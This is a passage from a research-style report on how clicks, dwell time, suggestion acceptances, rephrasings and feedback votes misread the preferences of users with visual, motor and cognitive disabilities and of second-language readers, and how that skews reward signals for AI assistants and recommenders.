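In the 2007 study, blind participants visited most of the same kinds of pages as sighted participants, including pages with unlabeled images and other common accessibility problems. The exception was pages that changed after loading. Sighted participants interacted with 0.77 new or altered elements per page, and blind participants with 0.04.

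The blind participants may not have known the new element was there. Many screen readers of the time worked from a stored copy of the page, and Borodin and colleagues report that until shortly before 2010 these screen readers updated the copy only when a new page loaded. A recommender might interpret that gap as lack of interest in what the element offered.

The exact figures from 2007 are a poor guide to current behavior because the web and the software have changed a great deal. Far more pages now update themselves, and developers can mark a region as "live" so that a screen reader announces changes there. The same underlying problem now arises with chatbots, whose answers appear on a page that is already open, often a few words at a time.

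### Chatbots

The steps a blind user must take to read a chatbot's answer depend on how its developers built the page. The study website in *Touching or Chatting* (2026) used hidden live regions to read out each reply as it arrived, and gave every message a heading so that users could jump between them. On such a page, someone can hear a whole answer without pressing a key, so a good answer may leave no trace.

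Elsewhere, the same person may have to search for the reply. In *Changes to ChatGPT on MacOS*, a March 2026 discussion on AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, one user reported that ChatGPT's responses were not read out, so she had to check for them manually. Some of the user reports analyzed in *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) describe streamed text that made screen readers freeze or skip lines. A user who then goes back over the answer adds dwell time and revisits that are unrelated to its content.

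Copying an answer usually counts in its favor. A participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) could hear an answer through JAWS, a widely used screen reader, and wanted to copy it but could not find it on the page. The log would contain no copy event, even though the participant thought the answer was worth keeping.

Illinois State University's *Tips for Using Assistive Technology with ChatGPT* (2024) warned that various buttons on the site had no labels. By March 2026, according to one user in the AppleVis discussion, ChatGPT's "Good Response" and "Bad Response" buttons had labels but sat inside an extra group that the screen reader announced on entry and exit. Another user thought the problems might be specific to Macs. Each extra announcement makes giving feedback a little more tedious, which could make people less likely to give it even if their opinion of the answers stays the same.

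A feature can also go unused because people cannot reach it. In another AppleVis post, *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA* (July 2026), a paying subscriber reported being unable to select major features that mouse users apparently could. In ChatGPT's usage figures, this person would look the same as someone who had no interest in those features.

Approval can be an unreliable signal even when a user can express it easily. In *Q&A or Document-Based?* (Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 16 screen-reader users explored two fictional worlds, one through a chatbot and the other through 25 linked documents. Participants covered more of the material with the documents, an average of 11.4 documents compared with 9.3 with the chatbot, and gained a fuller and more accurate understanding. Yet many preferred the chatbot and believed they had learned more from it.

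Nine participants had trouble getting an overview from the chatbot, some because they did not know what to ask. So their follow-up questions may have been attempts to find out what information was available rather than complaints about the previous answer. The study had no sighted comparison group, so it cannot show whether screen-reader users are more likely than others to overestimate what they learned.

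### Coding assistants

Accepting a suggestion is one of the clearest positive signals a coding assistant can record, but some blind programmers accept suggestions before judging them. Chen and colleagues watched 16 screen-reader users work with GitHub Copilot, then had them use it in their own programming for two weeks. In the observed session, reviewing Copilot's output took almost 12 minutes on average, longer than any other activity. Participants checked code in the editor slightly more often after accepting it than before (2.6 times versus 2.1). One said that another assistant, Cline, was so awkward to review that he often accepted its suggestions automatically, then read the files and tested the code.

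For this programmer, acceptance is almost no indication of quality. A better signal would be whether the code is still there later, which Cursor measured when it tested Composer, provided he notices everything that changed. He said that accepting first made the changes harder to notice.

Pauses are just as ambiguous. Copilot plays a continuous sound while it generates a response, and one participant used that time to work on something else. Another wrote long prompts in a separate editor because the arrow keys in Copilot's input box brought up old prompts instead of moving between lines. Copilot would receive the finished text but no record of the minutes spent writing and revising it.

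Unwanted suggestions may also disrupt blind programmers more than sighted ones. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, reports that a sighted programmer can glance at a suggestion and keep typing, while a screen-reader user hears it. A reward like Cursor's, which subtracts the same 0.25 for every rejection, does not reflect that difference. Some of the professionals had given up on the standard interfaces and written their own programs to reach the AI models directly, so the product's logs don't record their clicks and pauses.

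### Magnifiers

People who enlarge the screen produce another kind of trace, which varies with the tool. Of the 22 people with low vision in *Improving Low-Vision Chart Accessibility via On-Cursor Visual Context* (2026), 14 used a screen magnifier, 10 changed the browser's zoom level and three pinched to zoom, with some combining methods. *Quantifying the Cost of Manual Navigation* (2026) distinguishes full-screen magnifiers, where the user moves an enlarged view around the page, from lens magnifiers, which enlarge one area and leave the rest visible for orientation.

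With browser zoom, less text fits in the window, so reading the same article takes more scrolling. A full-screen magnifier often follows the mouse, so its user may sweep the pointer along every line. A website would record a lot of pointer movement, which could look like restlessness or intense interest. The pointer's position might be a better guide to what this person is reading than it is for most sighted users, but it is a worse guide for someone using a screen reader. A single correction for all "visually impaired users" would therefore be wrong for magnifier users, screen-reader users, or both.

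There is little direct evidence about magnifier traces. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues recruited one person who used both a magnifier and a screen reader, but excluded that person from their analysis of behavior to simplify it. They also had an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempt the tasks while seeing only a view magnified to 150%. It made 65 mouse actions per task, up from 38 with the normal view, and its success rate fell from 78% to 28%. The agent did not reproduce the details of how people use assistive technology, so these figures cannot replace recordings of people with low vision.

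## What motor disabilities do to clicks, typing and gestures

Interaction data from people with motor disabilities often contin actions they did not intend, such as clicks beside a button, taps that turn into swipes, or a second finger touching the screen. Engineers can misread these as choices. Other actions are so slow or tiring that people skip them, and the preferences those actions would have shown are missing from the data.

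### Five ways of operating a computer

Many people with unsteady hands use an ordinary mouse. *Goal Crossing with Mice and Trackballs for People with Motor Impairments* (Wobbrock and Gajos, 2008) cites an earlier study by Trewin and Pain, in which 15 of 20 people with motor impairments had difficulty pointing and clicking. The mouse moved during 28.1% of their clicks. Many had tried other devices but often preferred a standard mouse or trackball, partly because it was familiar. A website therefore receives ordinary mouse data from them, but the pointer's path wanders more and some clicks become short drags.

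On a touchscreen, software called a gesture recognizer classifies each touch as a tap, a swipe or a long press, based on the finger's position, its movement and how long it stayed down. If a finger slides during a tap, the app may record a swipe or nothing at all.

A person who can make only one reliable movement may use a single switch, such as one mounted on a wheelchair headrest. *Telling tales*, an article on communication technology, describes how the computer highlights one row of choices after another until the user presses the switch, then each item in that row in turn until the user presses again. On a grid of six rows of six letters, with one second per step, the average letter takes about seven seconds. A website may receive these letters one at a time, or the whole message at once if the person wrote it in another program.

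With eye control, a camera tracks where the user is looking, and the user presses a key by looking at it for a fixed time. Engineers call this "dwell time", a term also used for the unrelated measure of how long someone spends on a page. The software may convert the gaze into pointer movements and clicks. A reward model that treats gaze as interest could be badly wrong about these users, because they have to stare at a button to press it.

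People who use speech recognition dictate text and speak commands. The product may receive a whole phrase at once, followed by corrections if the software transcribed it incorrectly.

*Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*, a review of 39 studies, gives average typing speeds for four of these methods. The range for eye control comes from *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances*, a review of tools for people with speech disabilities. The last column of the table is inferred from how each method works.

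| Method | Words per minute | What a website would probably record |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 15.4 | Phrases arriving at once, then corrections |
| Physical keyboard | 12.5 | About one character per second |
| Eye control | 8–10 | A character every 1.2 to 1.5 seconds |
| On-screen keyboard with a pointer | 4.2 | A character every three seconds |
| On-screen keyboard with scanning | 1.7 | A character every seven seconds |

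People normally speak at 125 to 185 words a minute, so dictation at 15.4 is surprisingly slow. Correcting errors probably takes much of the time, and some users' disabilities also affect their speech.

Individuals differ widely from these averages. *Text entry rate for people with physical disabilities*, an infographic based on 177 data points, reports rates from 0.5 to 48 words a minute. The median is 5.6, a tenth of the 56 words a minute it gives for touch typists without disabilities.

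### Why small buttons cost more

Fitts's law predicts how long it takes to move a pointer to a target:

T = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

T is the time, D is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. The logarithm measures the difficulty of the movement in bits and rises as the target gets smaller or farther away. The constant *a* is the part of the time that does not depend on difficulty, and *b* is the extra time for each bit. Researchers estimate both by having people click targets of various sizes at various distances.

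Wobbrock and Gajos did this with eight people with motor impairments, including Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and spinal cord injuries, and eight people without. For mouse users without impairments, *a* was 270 milliseconds and *b* was 173 milliseconds per bit. For those with impairments, the figures were 521 and 326.

Suppose a thumbs-up button is 16 pixels wide and the pointer is 240 pixels away. D/W + 1 is then 16, so the difficulty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The predicted time is 270 + 4 × 173 milliseconds, or 0.96 seconds, for someone without an impairment, and 521 + 4 × 326 milliseconds, or 1.83 seconds, for someone with one. With an 80-pixel button, the difficulty would be 2 bits and the times 0.62 and 1.17 seconds. The smaller button therefore adds 0.35 seconds for the first person and 0.65 for the second. For the participants with impairments who used a trackball, *b* was 568,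 and the small button would take 2.8 seconds.

An extra second will not stop someone from pressing "Send" if they need an answer. It might stop them from rating the answer afterwards, since they gain little from it and the rating buttons are often small. A higher *b* could therefore make a person less likely to give feedback. This is an inference, since Wobbrock and Gajos measured movements and not willingness to give feedback. Their times also exclude attempts in which the person missed.

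Fitts's law describes groups better than it describes individuals. Wobbrock and Gajos found that it fitted both groups well, but they were fitting averages. Sharif, Pao and colleagues (2020), in *The Reliability of Fitts's Law as a Movement Model*, fitted it separately to each of 20 people with limited fine motor function and 30 without, in two sessions each. It met the usual standard for a good fit in 3 of the 40 sessions with the first group and 39 of the 60 with the second. So an engineer could not reliably correct one person's click times using the formula and a group's average *b*.

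### Misses, slips and extra touches

Touchscreens remove the need to steer a pointer, but they can make errors more common. In *Comparing Touchscreen and Mouse Input Performance*, Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues (2017) tested 16 people with upper-body motor impairments and 16 without on tapping, dragging and two other tasks. The group with impairments took about twice as long, and its touchscreen error rate was 25.1%, versus 3.2% for the other group. When the task was to hit a target, people with impairments missed 7.4% of the time with a mouse and 24.9% with a finger.

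Across the four touchscreen tasks, people with impairments made errors on 42.1% of attempts with targets 6 millimeters wide and on 7.0% with targets 18 millimeters wide. People without impairments made errors on 7.4% of attempts with the smallest targets and almost none with the largest. They were younger, averaging 20 years old compared with 42, so age may account for some of the gap between the groups.

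Findlater and colleagues also counted extra touches, such as a knuckle resting on the screen while a finger taps. These occurred in 5.7% of tapping attempts and 21.3% of dragging attempts by people with impairments. Five of these 16 people made none, while one made at least one in 71% of attempts. The whole comparison group made four in total. Phones can register an extra touch as a two-finger gesture, so dragging to select a sentence might zoom the page instead.

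Sliding during a tap is also common. Trewin, Swart and Pettick (2013), in *Physical Accessibility of Touchscreen Smartphones*, watched 16 people with dexterity impairments use iPhone apps and compared them with 10 colleagues without disabilities. 49% of the participants' taps began and ended on the target, compared with all of the colleagues' taps. The finger moved during 81% of the participants' touches and 2% of the colleagues'. The median touch covered 9 millimeters, more than the width of many buttons. Slipping also made double taps difficult, because the finger has to hit the same place twice quickly.

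Evidence on swiping is mixed. *Motor-Impaired and Touchscreen Accessibility* (Nicolau, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2017) summarizes a comparison of 15 tetraplegic and 18 able-bodied users in which directional gestures were the least accurate technique for the tetraplegic group. Findlater and colleagues concluded that swiping is accessible, because the most similar task they tested, steering a finger along a path, was not disproportionately hard for people with impairments. They suggest that participants in the earlier research had less touchscreen experience. If an app uses a left swipe to mean "not interested", the reliability of that signal could therefore depend on users' touchscreen experience as well as their disabilities.

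### Everyday use

Researchers studying ordinary touchscreen use have to work out which target a person meant to hit, whereas a laboratory test specifies it. For *Motor-Impaired Touchscreen Interactions in the Wild*, Montague, Nicolau and Hanson (2014) gave nine people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease and essential tremor a Sudoku game for four weeks. Because the rules of Sudoku limit which moves make sense, the researchers could use the state of the game to distinguish intended taps from errors.

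Across 23,474 gestures, the device's standard recognizer was 82.9% accurate. Of the gestures it failed to recognize, 39.9% were on the right target but did not meet its timing or movement requirements. In these cases, the app receives no tap even though the person chose a target and touched it.

The participants' touches also varied significantly from one session to the next. When Montague and colleagues built recognizers from each person's past behavior, median accuracy was 79.7%, below the 85% median for the device's own recognizer. Recognizers matched to the current session reached 95.1%. Sharif and colleagues found similar instability with a mouse. Pointing efficiency changed by 9.2% for people with limited fine motor function and 2.9% for others between sessions no more than two days apart. A product that learned a user's normal speed in one session might therefore misinterpret the same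 person in the next.

*Input Accessibility* (Findlater and Zhang, 2020) studied 318 people aged 18 to 83, of whom 53% reported a motor impairment. The researchers warn against inferring how someone will perform from their age and the abilities they report.

Data cleaning can remove data from the people whose behavior is hardest to interpret. In pointing experiments, researchers often have participants repeat any attempt that ends far from the target, assuming the participant was distracted. In the study by Findlater and colleagues, this rule flagged 4.5% of attempts by people with impairments and 0.5% of attempts by people without, so the researchers analyzed the first attempts anyway.

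Gajos, Reinecke and Herrmann (2012), in *Accurate Measurements of Pointing Performance from In Situ Observations*, recorded 18 people's mouse movements over several weeks of everyday browsing. They trained software to separate deliberate movements from those affected by distractions, such as watching television, and the filtered data closely matched the results of a formal pointing test. But no participant reported a major impairment, and the software relied on features such as how often the pointer changed direction. In Wobbrock and Gajos's study, mouse users with impairments changed direction 8.5 times per movement, compared with 4.1 for those without. A filter trained only on people without major impairments might therefore mistake a careful movement by someone with a tremor for a distracted one and discard it.

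Gajos and colleagues also counted a new movement whenever the pointer had been still for a second. If someone rests halfway to a button, only the second half counts, and the movement looks shorter and quicker than it was. The rule works well for measuring people without major impairments, which was its original purpose, but a company that applied it to all its users could underestimate how hard its buttons are to reach.

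### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Someone who types slowly has more reason to accept a mediocre suggestion. A messaging app might offer "Thanks, that works for me" to a person who would rather write "Thanks, but could we make it an hour later?" Typing those nine words takes about 10 seconds at 56 words a minute and more than five minutes at 1.7. The slower typist may accept the suggestion despite the inconvenient time, and the app records the same acceptance as it would from someone who was happy with the wording.

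Researchers have measured how much effort typing takes people with motor disabilities and, in part, how much assistance helps. In *Using large language models to accelerate communication*, two men who could not speak or move their limbs because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) typed with their eyes. Both typed significantly faster and with fewer keystrokes when a language model expanded initials and partly spelled words into full phrases. According to *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026), people in general often find that word suggestions reduce effort, even though checking them takes time and attention. The idea that people with motor disabilities accept worse suggestions is an inference from the effort typing takes them.

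The effect could also go the other way. A switch user may have to scan to a suggestion before accepting it, and undoing a wrong one takes more scanning. They might therefore accept only suggestions that are almost certainly right. For these users, acceptance would be a stronger sign of quality than usual, and a low acceptance rate would not mean the suggestions were poor.

*It's Complicated* (2026), a paper on AI tools for people who communicate through typed text or symbols, proposes having users review their own logs and rate how accurate their AI-assisted messages were and how much control they kept over them. These ratings would show how often people had accepted something they did not mean. Laboratory tests often miss this because researchers tell participants what to communicate.

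Rejections are ambiguous too. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* cites gaze research in which people often typed words by hand even though the right suggestion was available. A rule that treats further typing as rejection would count unnoticed suggestions as rejected.

A time limit can cause a product to log a slow acceptance as a rejection. On the six-by-six scanning grid described earlier, a Tab key at the start of the last row takes about seven seconds to reach. If the user misses that row once, they must wait another six seconds for it to return. Under the 10-second rule in RLinf's reproduction of Cursor's method, the product would already have logged a rejection. The mouse is less likely to cause late acceptances, since even the slow trackball movement in the Fitts's law example took under three seconds.

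### Answers left unedited

When a user leaves text unchanged, developers may count it as a success, as Cursor did when it tested Composer. But a person may leave a mistake because correcting it is harder than living with it.

In *Accessibility in Context*, a study of everyday smartphone use, participants with motor impairments found correcting text especially frustrating because the selection controls were so small. They also found dictation on phones inadequate compared with desktop computers. These findings, along with the slow typing speeds and the difficulty of dragging, are good evidence that editing is harder for them than for other users.

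People with motor disabilities may leave more errors in AI-written text because editing takes them more effort, but how many they leave is inferred rather than measured. If a drafted email calls a colleague "Mr. Lee" instead of "Dr. Lee", a fast typist can fix it in three seconds. Someone using a switch might send it as it is and trust Dr. Lee to understand. A model trained to produce text that users leave unedited would then be rewarded as if the title were correct, and this would happen more often with the users who find errors hardest to fix.

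### Accidental votes and missing reactions

Accidental taps on a rating button can outnumber intentional votes because people rarely vote. Suppose an assistant places its copy button next to thumbs-down. A user with a tremor tries to copy 100 answers, and five of those taps land on thumbs-down instead. Over the same period, she deliberately gives three answers a thumbs-down. Five of her eight negative votes are on answers she liked enough to copy. She could cancel them, but each would require an accurate tap on the same small button.

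Studies have measured the miss rates and extra touches, but the number of accidental votes is inferred. It would depend on the size and spacing of the buttons and on whether the product asks for confirmation. If accidental taps are equally likely to land on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the errors may partly cancel out, but the votes would still be a less reliable measure of which answers were good.

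Reactions that need a long press, like the hearts used to train Meta's chatbot, require the user to keep a finger down without moving it far. The median touch in Trewin and colleagues' study slid 9 millimeters, so many of those participants would probably have trouble giving a heart. A person who is slow to lift their finger may open the reaction menu when they only meant to tap. Both effects are inferred from how the gesture works.

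Accessibility settings can help with some of this, but only if people find them and can use them. Trewin and colleagues found that their participants were almost entirely unaware of these settings. The iPhone's Zoom feature required a three-finger slide, and none of the 10 people who tried it could do it. A company that looked for users with motor disabilities by checking who had turned on such features would have missed most of this group.

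## Reading time and rephrasing among non-native readers and people with cognitive disabilities

Many second-language readers, and many people with dyslexia or autism, use a mouse and keyboard much as other people do, with few missed clicks or long runs of arrow keys. They differ mainly in how long they spend reading and how often they rephrase a question. Products usually count long reading time in favor of an answer and rephrasing against it, so both signals can be inaccurate for these users.

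### Reading speed and the 30-second rule

Adults reading silently in their first language average 238 words a minute across 190 studies with 18,573 participants, most of them university students. For English nonfiction, a typical range is 175 to 300.

Reading speed in a second language depends heavily on proficiency. When Dutch speakers with reasonably good English read half a novel in each language, they were 17% slower in English. Japanese university students with at least six years of English lessons were much slower, even on easy passages. Those who answered more than 75% of the comprehension questions correctly read 139 words a minute, and the rest read 61.

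Suppose an assistant gives the same 400-word answer to two people, one reading at 238 words a minute and the other at 139. The first finishes in 101 seconds and the second in 173. If the product counts at least 30 seconds of reading as a success, both count, so slow reading doesn't put the second person at a disadvantage in this case.

The rule fails when people stop early. In 30 seconds, the first person reads 119 words and the second reads 70. Suppose both realize at the 90th word that the answer is about the wrong tax form, and leave. The first has spent 23 seconds and the second 39, so the product logs a failure for the first and a success for the second. The same thing happens if the first 90 words tell them everything they need. Whenever both people stop between the 70th and the 119th word, their labels differ only because of their reading speed.

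An upper limit on reading time causes a different error. If engineers treat anything over two minutes as confusion or a forgotten tab, they record a failure when a slower reader takes longer than that to read the whole answer.

Giving slower readers a longer threshold would help only partly, because each person's reading speed also varies. In one comparison, people read easy texts at 262 words a minute and difficult ones at 182. Students took 69 minutes to read a textbook chapter at home, while others took 34 minutes to read it in a laboratory. The two groups understood it equally well.

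In *CELER*, Berzak, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) tracked the eye movements of 69 native English speakers and 296 learners as they read 156 sentences each from the *Wall Street Journal*. Learners spent 693 milliseconds on average on each word they looked at, compared with 362 for native speakers. They also skipped fewer words (20% compared with 36%), but were hardly more likely to jump back to earlier text. If a product used backward jumps as its sign of confusion, it would barely distinguish the two groups, even though total reading time would show a large difference.

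The gap was much smaller in an older dataset that Berzak and colleagues analyzed for comparison, in which 19 Dutch university students and 14 native English speakers read an Agatha Christie novel. The Dutch students spent 13% longer than the native speakers on each word they looked at, compared with 92% longer for the learners in the newer dataset. Those learners were far more varied, with five first languages and a wide range of proficiency. The task may also have mattered, since participants in the newer dataset read isolated sentences and answered a question after each one, which encourages rereading.

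Berzak and Levy found in *Eye Movement Traces of Linguistic Knowledge in Native and Non-Native Reading* that the most proficient second-language readers have eye movements close to those of native readers. *Oculomotor Behavior of L2 Readers with Typologically Distant L1 Background* cites a comparison of Chinese and Arabic readers of English in which first language also influenced how long their eyes rested on a word. A single "non-native" adjustment to reading time would therefore be too large for some people and too small for others.

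### Searching in a second language

People searching in a second language may plan to search several times. According to research reviewed in *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025), some translate a query from their first language, while others start with simple keywords and refine them using words from the results. In one of the reviewed studies, Hungarian participants preferred shorter queries when searching in English. People who start with simple keywords use the first query partly to find vocabulary, so a second query may mean that they found it.

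Some second queries do follow worse results. *Mind Your Language* (2013) asked non-native English speakers to put search tasks into their own words for Google's voice search. Their phrasing pushed the most relevant results 20–30% lower in the rankings. The study was preliminary, and search engines have changed a lot since. But if a person rephrases because the best result was too far down the list, the usual interpretation is correct.

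Saving a document is also an uncertain sign of success. Brazier and Harvey (2017), in *Strangers in a Strange Land*, gave four search tasks to ten students who spoke English as a second language. The students found the tasks easy and believed they were bookmarking relevant documents, but many of their choices were only partly or loosely relevant. A product that treats bookmarks as approval would learn to recommend those documents. The study had no native-speaking group, so the errors may not be specific to second-language searchers.

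In another experiment, Brazier and Harvey compared native and second-language speakers looking for UK government information. The second-language speakers relied more on help with their queries, looked further down the results, and did better the longer they read documents. Native speakers spent the most time reading, but those who read longer did not do better. Dwell time was a better guide to success for the second-language speakers than for the native-speaking majority. An engineer who discarded it for everyone with unusual reading times could lose useful evidence about them.

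The two groups in that experiment wrote queries of similar length and were equally good at recognizing when a query had failed. But in later experiments with government information, success, time and confidence differed with language proficiency, and the reading level of the documents also mattered. So the effect of proficiency on a trace probably depends on what the person has to read.

### Dyslexia

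Dyslexia is a learning disability that mainly affects reading and spelling. *Fixation Sequences as Time Series* (2026) puts its prevalence at 9–12% of the population. Other estimates range from 3% to 20%.

In *Searching databases without query-building aids*, Berget and Sandnes (2015) tested 20 Norwegian students with dyslexia and 20 without. Each student did ten searches in a library catalog that offered no suggestions and had no tolerance for misspellings. The students heard the tasks in a recorded synthetic voice, so they could not copy the spelling.

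| Average | Students with dyslexia | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 47.8 seconds | 29.0 seconds |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Time per query | 19.8 seconds | 17.0 seconds |
| Misspelled catalog queries | 44% | 26% |

The difference in time per query was not statistically significant, so most of the extra time came from searching again. Students with dyslexia also made more of their searches outside the catalog, nearly all on Google.

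The pattern changed when the software tolerated mistakes. Berget and Sandnes (2016), in *Do autocomplete functions reduce the impact of dyslexia on information-searching behavior?*, gave ten Google search tasks to 20 people with dyslexia and 20 without. They found no significant differences in time, number of queries or query length, even though the participants with dyslexia still misspelled more words. This suggests that the students in the catalog study made extra queries largely because the catalog rejected misspellings. Their rephrasing was a fair sign that the catalog had failed them, but weak evidence of whether the library had the right books.

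*An Eye Tracking Study of Web Search* (Palani, Fourney and colleagues, 2020), an American experiment, did find that people with dyslexia made more queries on a modern search engine. It observed 14 people with dyslexia and 13 without, aged 13 to 72. In the two tasks where participants wrote their own queries, those with dyslexia averaged 2.27 queries per task and the others 1.54. Participants with dyslexia also made 0.67 spelling errors per query, such as "dipest" for "deepest", while the comparison group made almost none. The analysis treated each person's two tasks as independent, which makes the difference in queries look more certain than it is. Some questions, such as how tennis rankings work, were also more open than those in the Norwegian experiments and may have given people more reason to search again.

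All 27 participants completed all six tasks. Those with dyslexia were slower on average in every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The groups were small and times varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Eye tracking showed clearer differences. When everyone saw the same results pages, participants with dyslexia inspected an average of 7.7 results and the others 3.2, although both groups opened about the same number of pages. Participants with dyslexia went back to the same results page 4.3 times, compared with 2.4 for the others. They usually read most of the page, while the comparison group skimmed the top and left side. They also looked at advertisements for 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.8. Under a gaze-based reward like the one Chang and colleagues tested, that difference could count as six times as much interest in the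 ads.

Some of this reading came after the search had succeeded. One participant with dyslexia told Palani and colleagues about continuing to look for supporting information even when the answer was at the top of the page. A search engine that treated the extra time as a sign of difficulty would penalize a results page that had provided the answer.

Berget and Sandnes summarize a pilot study in which five people with dyslexia ran fewer searches than five people without it, spent longer on each, and looked at fewer documents. Nobody in either group misspelled a query. People with dyslexia often have weaker working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, which may explain some of the difference. Palani and colleagues cite a study in which people with weaker working memory took longer to click a first result and opened fewer links. Dyslexia could therefore increase the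 number of queries because of spelling errors, or reduce it because each search takes so much effort.

Usage figures can also misrepresent which site people prefer. The participants with dyslexia in *When Trustworthy Information Becomes Inaccessible* considered an online encyclopedia highly credible and preferred it for factual questions. But its search box required accurate spelling, so they depended on Google, even though they found sorting through the results tiring. A company comparing visits would conclude that they liked Google better.

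Typing aids cause similar confusion. Morris, Ali and Vonessen (2018) interviewed ten adults with dyslexia and surveyed 81 adults with dyslexia and 80 without for *Understanding the Needs of Searchers with Dyslexia*. People with dyslexia reported relying heavily on voice input and autocomplete. Like slow typists, they might accept a suggestion that is not quite what they wanted, in their case because it is correctly spelled. In the Google experiment, the students with dyslexia watched the keyboard while typing and looked less at the screen and the suggestions, so they may have missed helpful ones.

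Asking people directly removes some of this ambiguity, but a rating can still combine two judgments. Microsoft Research's *In between the lines* (2018) describes research in which people with dyslexia gave highly correlated ratings for a page's readability and its relevance. A low rating may mean that the page was off topic, or that it had the right answer in long, dense lines. The rating is accurate in both cases, since a page someone can't get through is a poor result for them. But most other searchers may be happy with the same page, and their approval would outweigh the low rating in a pooled reward.

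### Autism and attention disorders

The best evidence on autistic adults concerns where they look on a page. In *Web Users with Autism*, Eraslan, Yaneva and colleagues (2018) showed screenshots of six websites to 18 autistic adults and a comparison group of 18. Participants had 30 seconds per page to find two things, such as a phone number for technical support. The autistic group averaged 10.8 correct answers out of 12 and the comparison group 11.6. This difference was not statistically significant, although the abstract describes autistic people as likely to be less successful.

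After technical problems, the researchers had usable eye-tracking data from 13 autistic participants and 17 others. On four of the six pages, the autistic participants' eyes followed a significantly longer path. On the page for Babylon, a translation program, their eyes stopped an average of 58 times, compared with 39 for the others. They also looked at more elements unrelated to the task on all six pages, but the difference was significant on only two. A busy page may therefore distract some autistic users, though the effect was not consistent in this study.

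Yaneva, Ha and colleagues (2019), in *Adults with High-functioning Autism Process Web Pages with Similar Accuracy*, also found that autistic adults got about as many answers right as other people but needed more effort to do it. A long visit from such a user can end in a correct answer even though a page that made the search easier would have served them better. Dwell time could make the harder page look more interesting, and the two pages would score equally on accuracy.

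Neither experiment shows how often autistic people click or rephrase. Eraslan and colleagues did not let participants scroll. A website without a camera would not have detected the longer gaze paths and might have recorded only a longer wait before the next click.

These studies provide even less evidence about attention disorders. In the library catalog experiment, three students with dyslexia and one without it had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or a related diagnosis. So did one adult with dyslexia in the American experiment. Those numbers are too small to separate the effects of ADHD from those of dyslexia.

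When researchers interrupted people reading difficult texts, the readers said their minds had wandered during 42% of the sentences. Mind wandering added almost a second to the reading time for a sentence, and readers were less likely to answer a question about it correctly. These readers did not have ADHD, so the findings are a rough guide to readers who do. If the minds of people with ADHD wander more often, their dwell times would include more time that reflects neither interest nor the difficulty of the text.

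People with more severe cognitive disabilities are mostly absent from this research. Eraslan and colleagues excluded anyone with an intellectual disability, and the Norwegian catalog experiment tested university students, who had already coped with years of academic reading. These results are not a sound basis for predicting the logged behavior of a product's users who have an intellectual disability, or aphasia after a stroke.

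### How the same behavior can mean opposite things

Two people can read at the same speed and get very different amounts from a text. When researchers asked students to study a text and then summarize it, those who kept returning to headings and topic sentences read at about 130 words a minute and wrote the best summaries, with 83% of the content correct. Another group read straight through at almost the same speed and wrote the worst summaries, with 66% correct, so dwell time alone could not have distinguished the two groups.

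A second question has at least as many explanations. Suppose someone asks an assistant how to recover a rental deposit, and the answer mentions "escrow". The user might then type one of these:

- "what is escrow". The first answer gave them a useful term, and they want to know more.
- "explain again easy words". The answer was correct but too hard to read.
- "how get deposit back from landlord spain". The answer was about the wrong country, perhaps because the first question did not name one.

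A rule that subtracts a point for every follow-up treats all three messages as the same failure. The penalty is reasonable for the second message, and would teach the assistant to write more plainly if training compared that answer with a simpler one. But the assistant can also avoid follow-up questions by putting every definition and exception into its first answer, so people who ask for simpler answers could get longer ones. Another 400 words would take the faster reader in the earlier example 101 seconds and the slower one almost three minutes.

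Copying, which usually counts as approval, can also be a sign of difficulty. A second-language reader may copy an answer into a translator because they can't understand it, and someone with dyslexia may paste it into a program that reads it aloud. If an assistant earns a point for each copy, difficult English could earn more points from these readers than plain English. Someone with the same difficulty who uses the browser's built-in translator may leave no copy event.

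The user's next action could help distinguish these cases. A user who copies an answer and then asks about it in Portuguese was probably translating it. If the user copies it and leaves, they may have finished the job or given up on reading the English, and the assistant usually cannot see where they pasted the text.

The experiments above involved search engines, web pages and reading, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference. Chatbots can often understand misspelled questions, as Google could in the Norwegian experiment, so people with dyslexia should have to rephrase less often. But chatbots answer in paragraphs instead of a list of short results. Spelling may therefore affect a chatbot's logs less than a search engine's, while reading speed may affect them more.

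### Complaining in writing

Some developers look for dissatisfaction in what users write next, as Cursor did when it tested Composer. A written complaint can be more informative than a pause or a click because the user may explain what went wrong.

Complaining about a response also takes more skill, because the user has to notice the problem, work out how to describe it and write something that the developer's software will recognize as a complaint. A fluent writer might type, "You've used last year's tax rate, and I asked for this year's." Someone with less English might write "year no correct" or simply ask the whole question again. A person with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to find the words. Someone with dyslexia risks misspelling something in each additional message.

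Each step can remove complaints from the data. The ten students in Brazier and Harvey's first study thought they had chosen relevant documents, so they would have had no reason to complain. Other people notice an error but decide explaining it is too much work. If the software learned mostly from fluent messages, it may also miss complaints with unusual grammar or spelling. The assistant would then learn more about the mistakes that bother confident writers than about those that bother other people.

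The software could also make the opposite mistake and label messages as complaints when they aren't. "Give again, short" might be a polite request from someone translating word by word, but the software could classify it as irritated. If it often labels short, ungrammatical messages as dissatisfied, these users would contribute too many negative labels. How often either error happens is unknown, and one product could make both.

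A thumbs-down button removes the need to write, but the user still has to judge the answer. Berget and Sandnes describe a study in which 16 people, eight of them with dyslexia, assessed search results. The participants without dyslexia marked more documents as irrelevant, and the share each person marked as irrelevant correlated with their working memory. BCS IRSG's *Creating accessible search engines for users with dyslexia* also describes a clear link between memory and judging relevance. With so few participants, the result is tentative, but it suggests that some users may give less negative feedback even when they can give it without writing.

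## How a group's preferences lose weight in the reward

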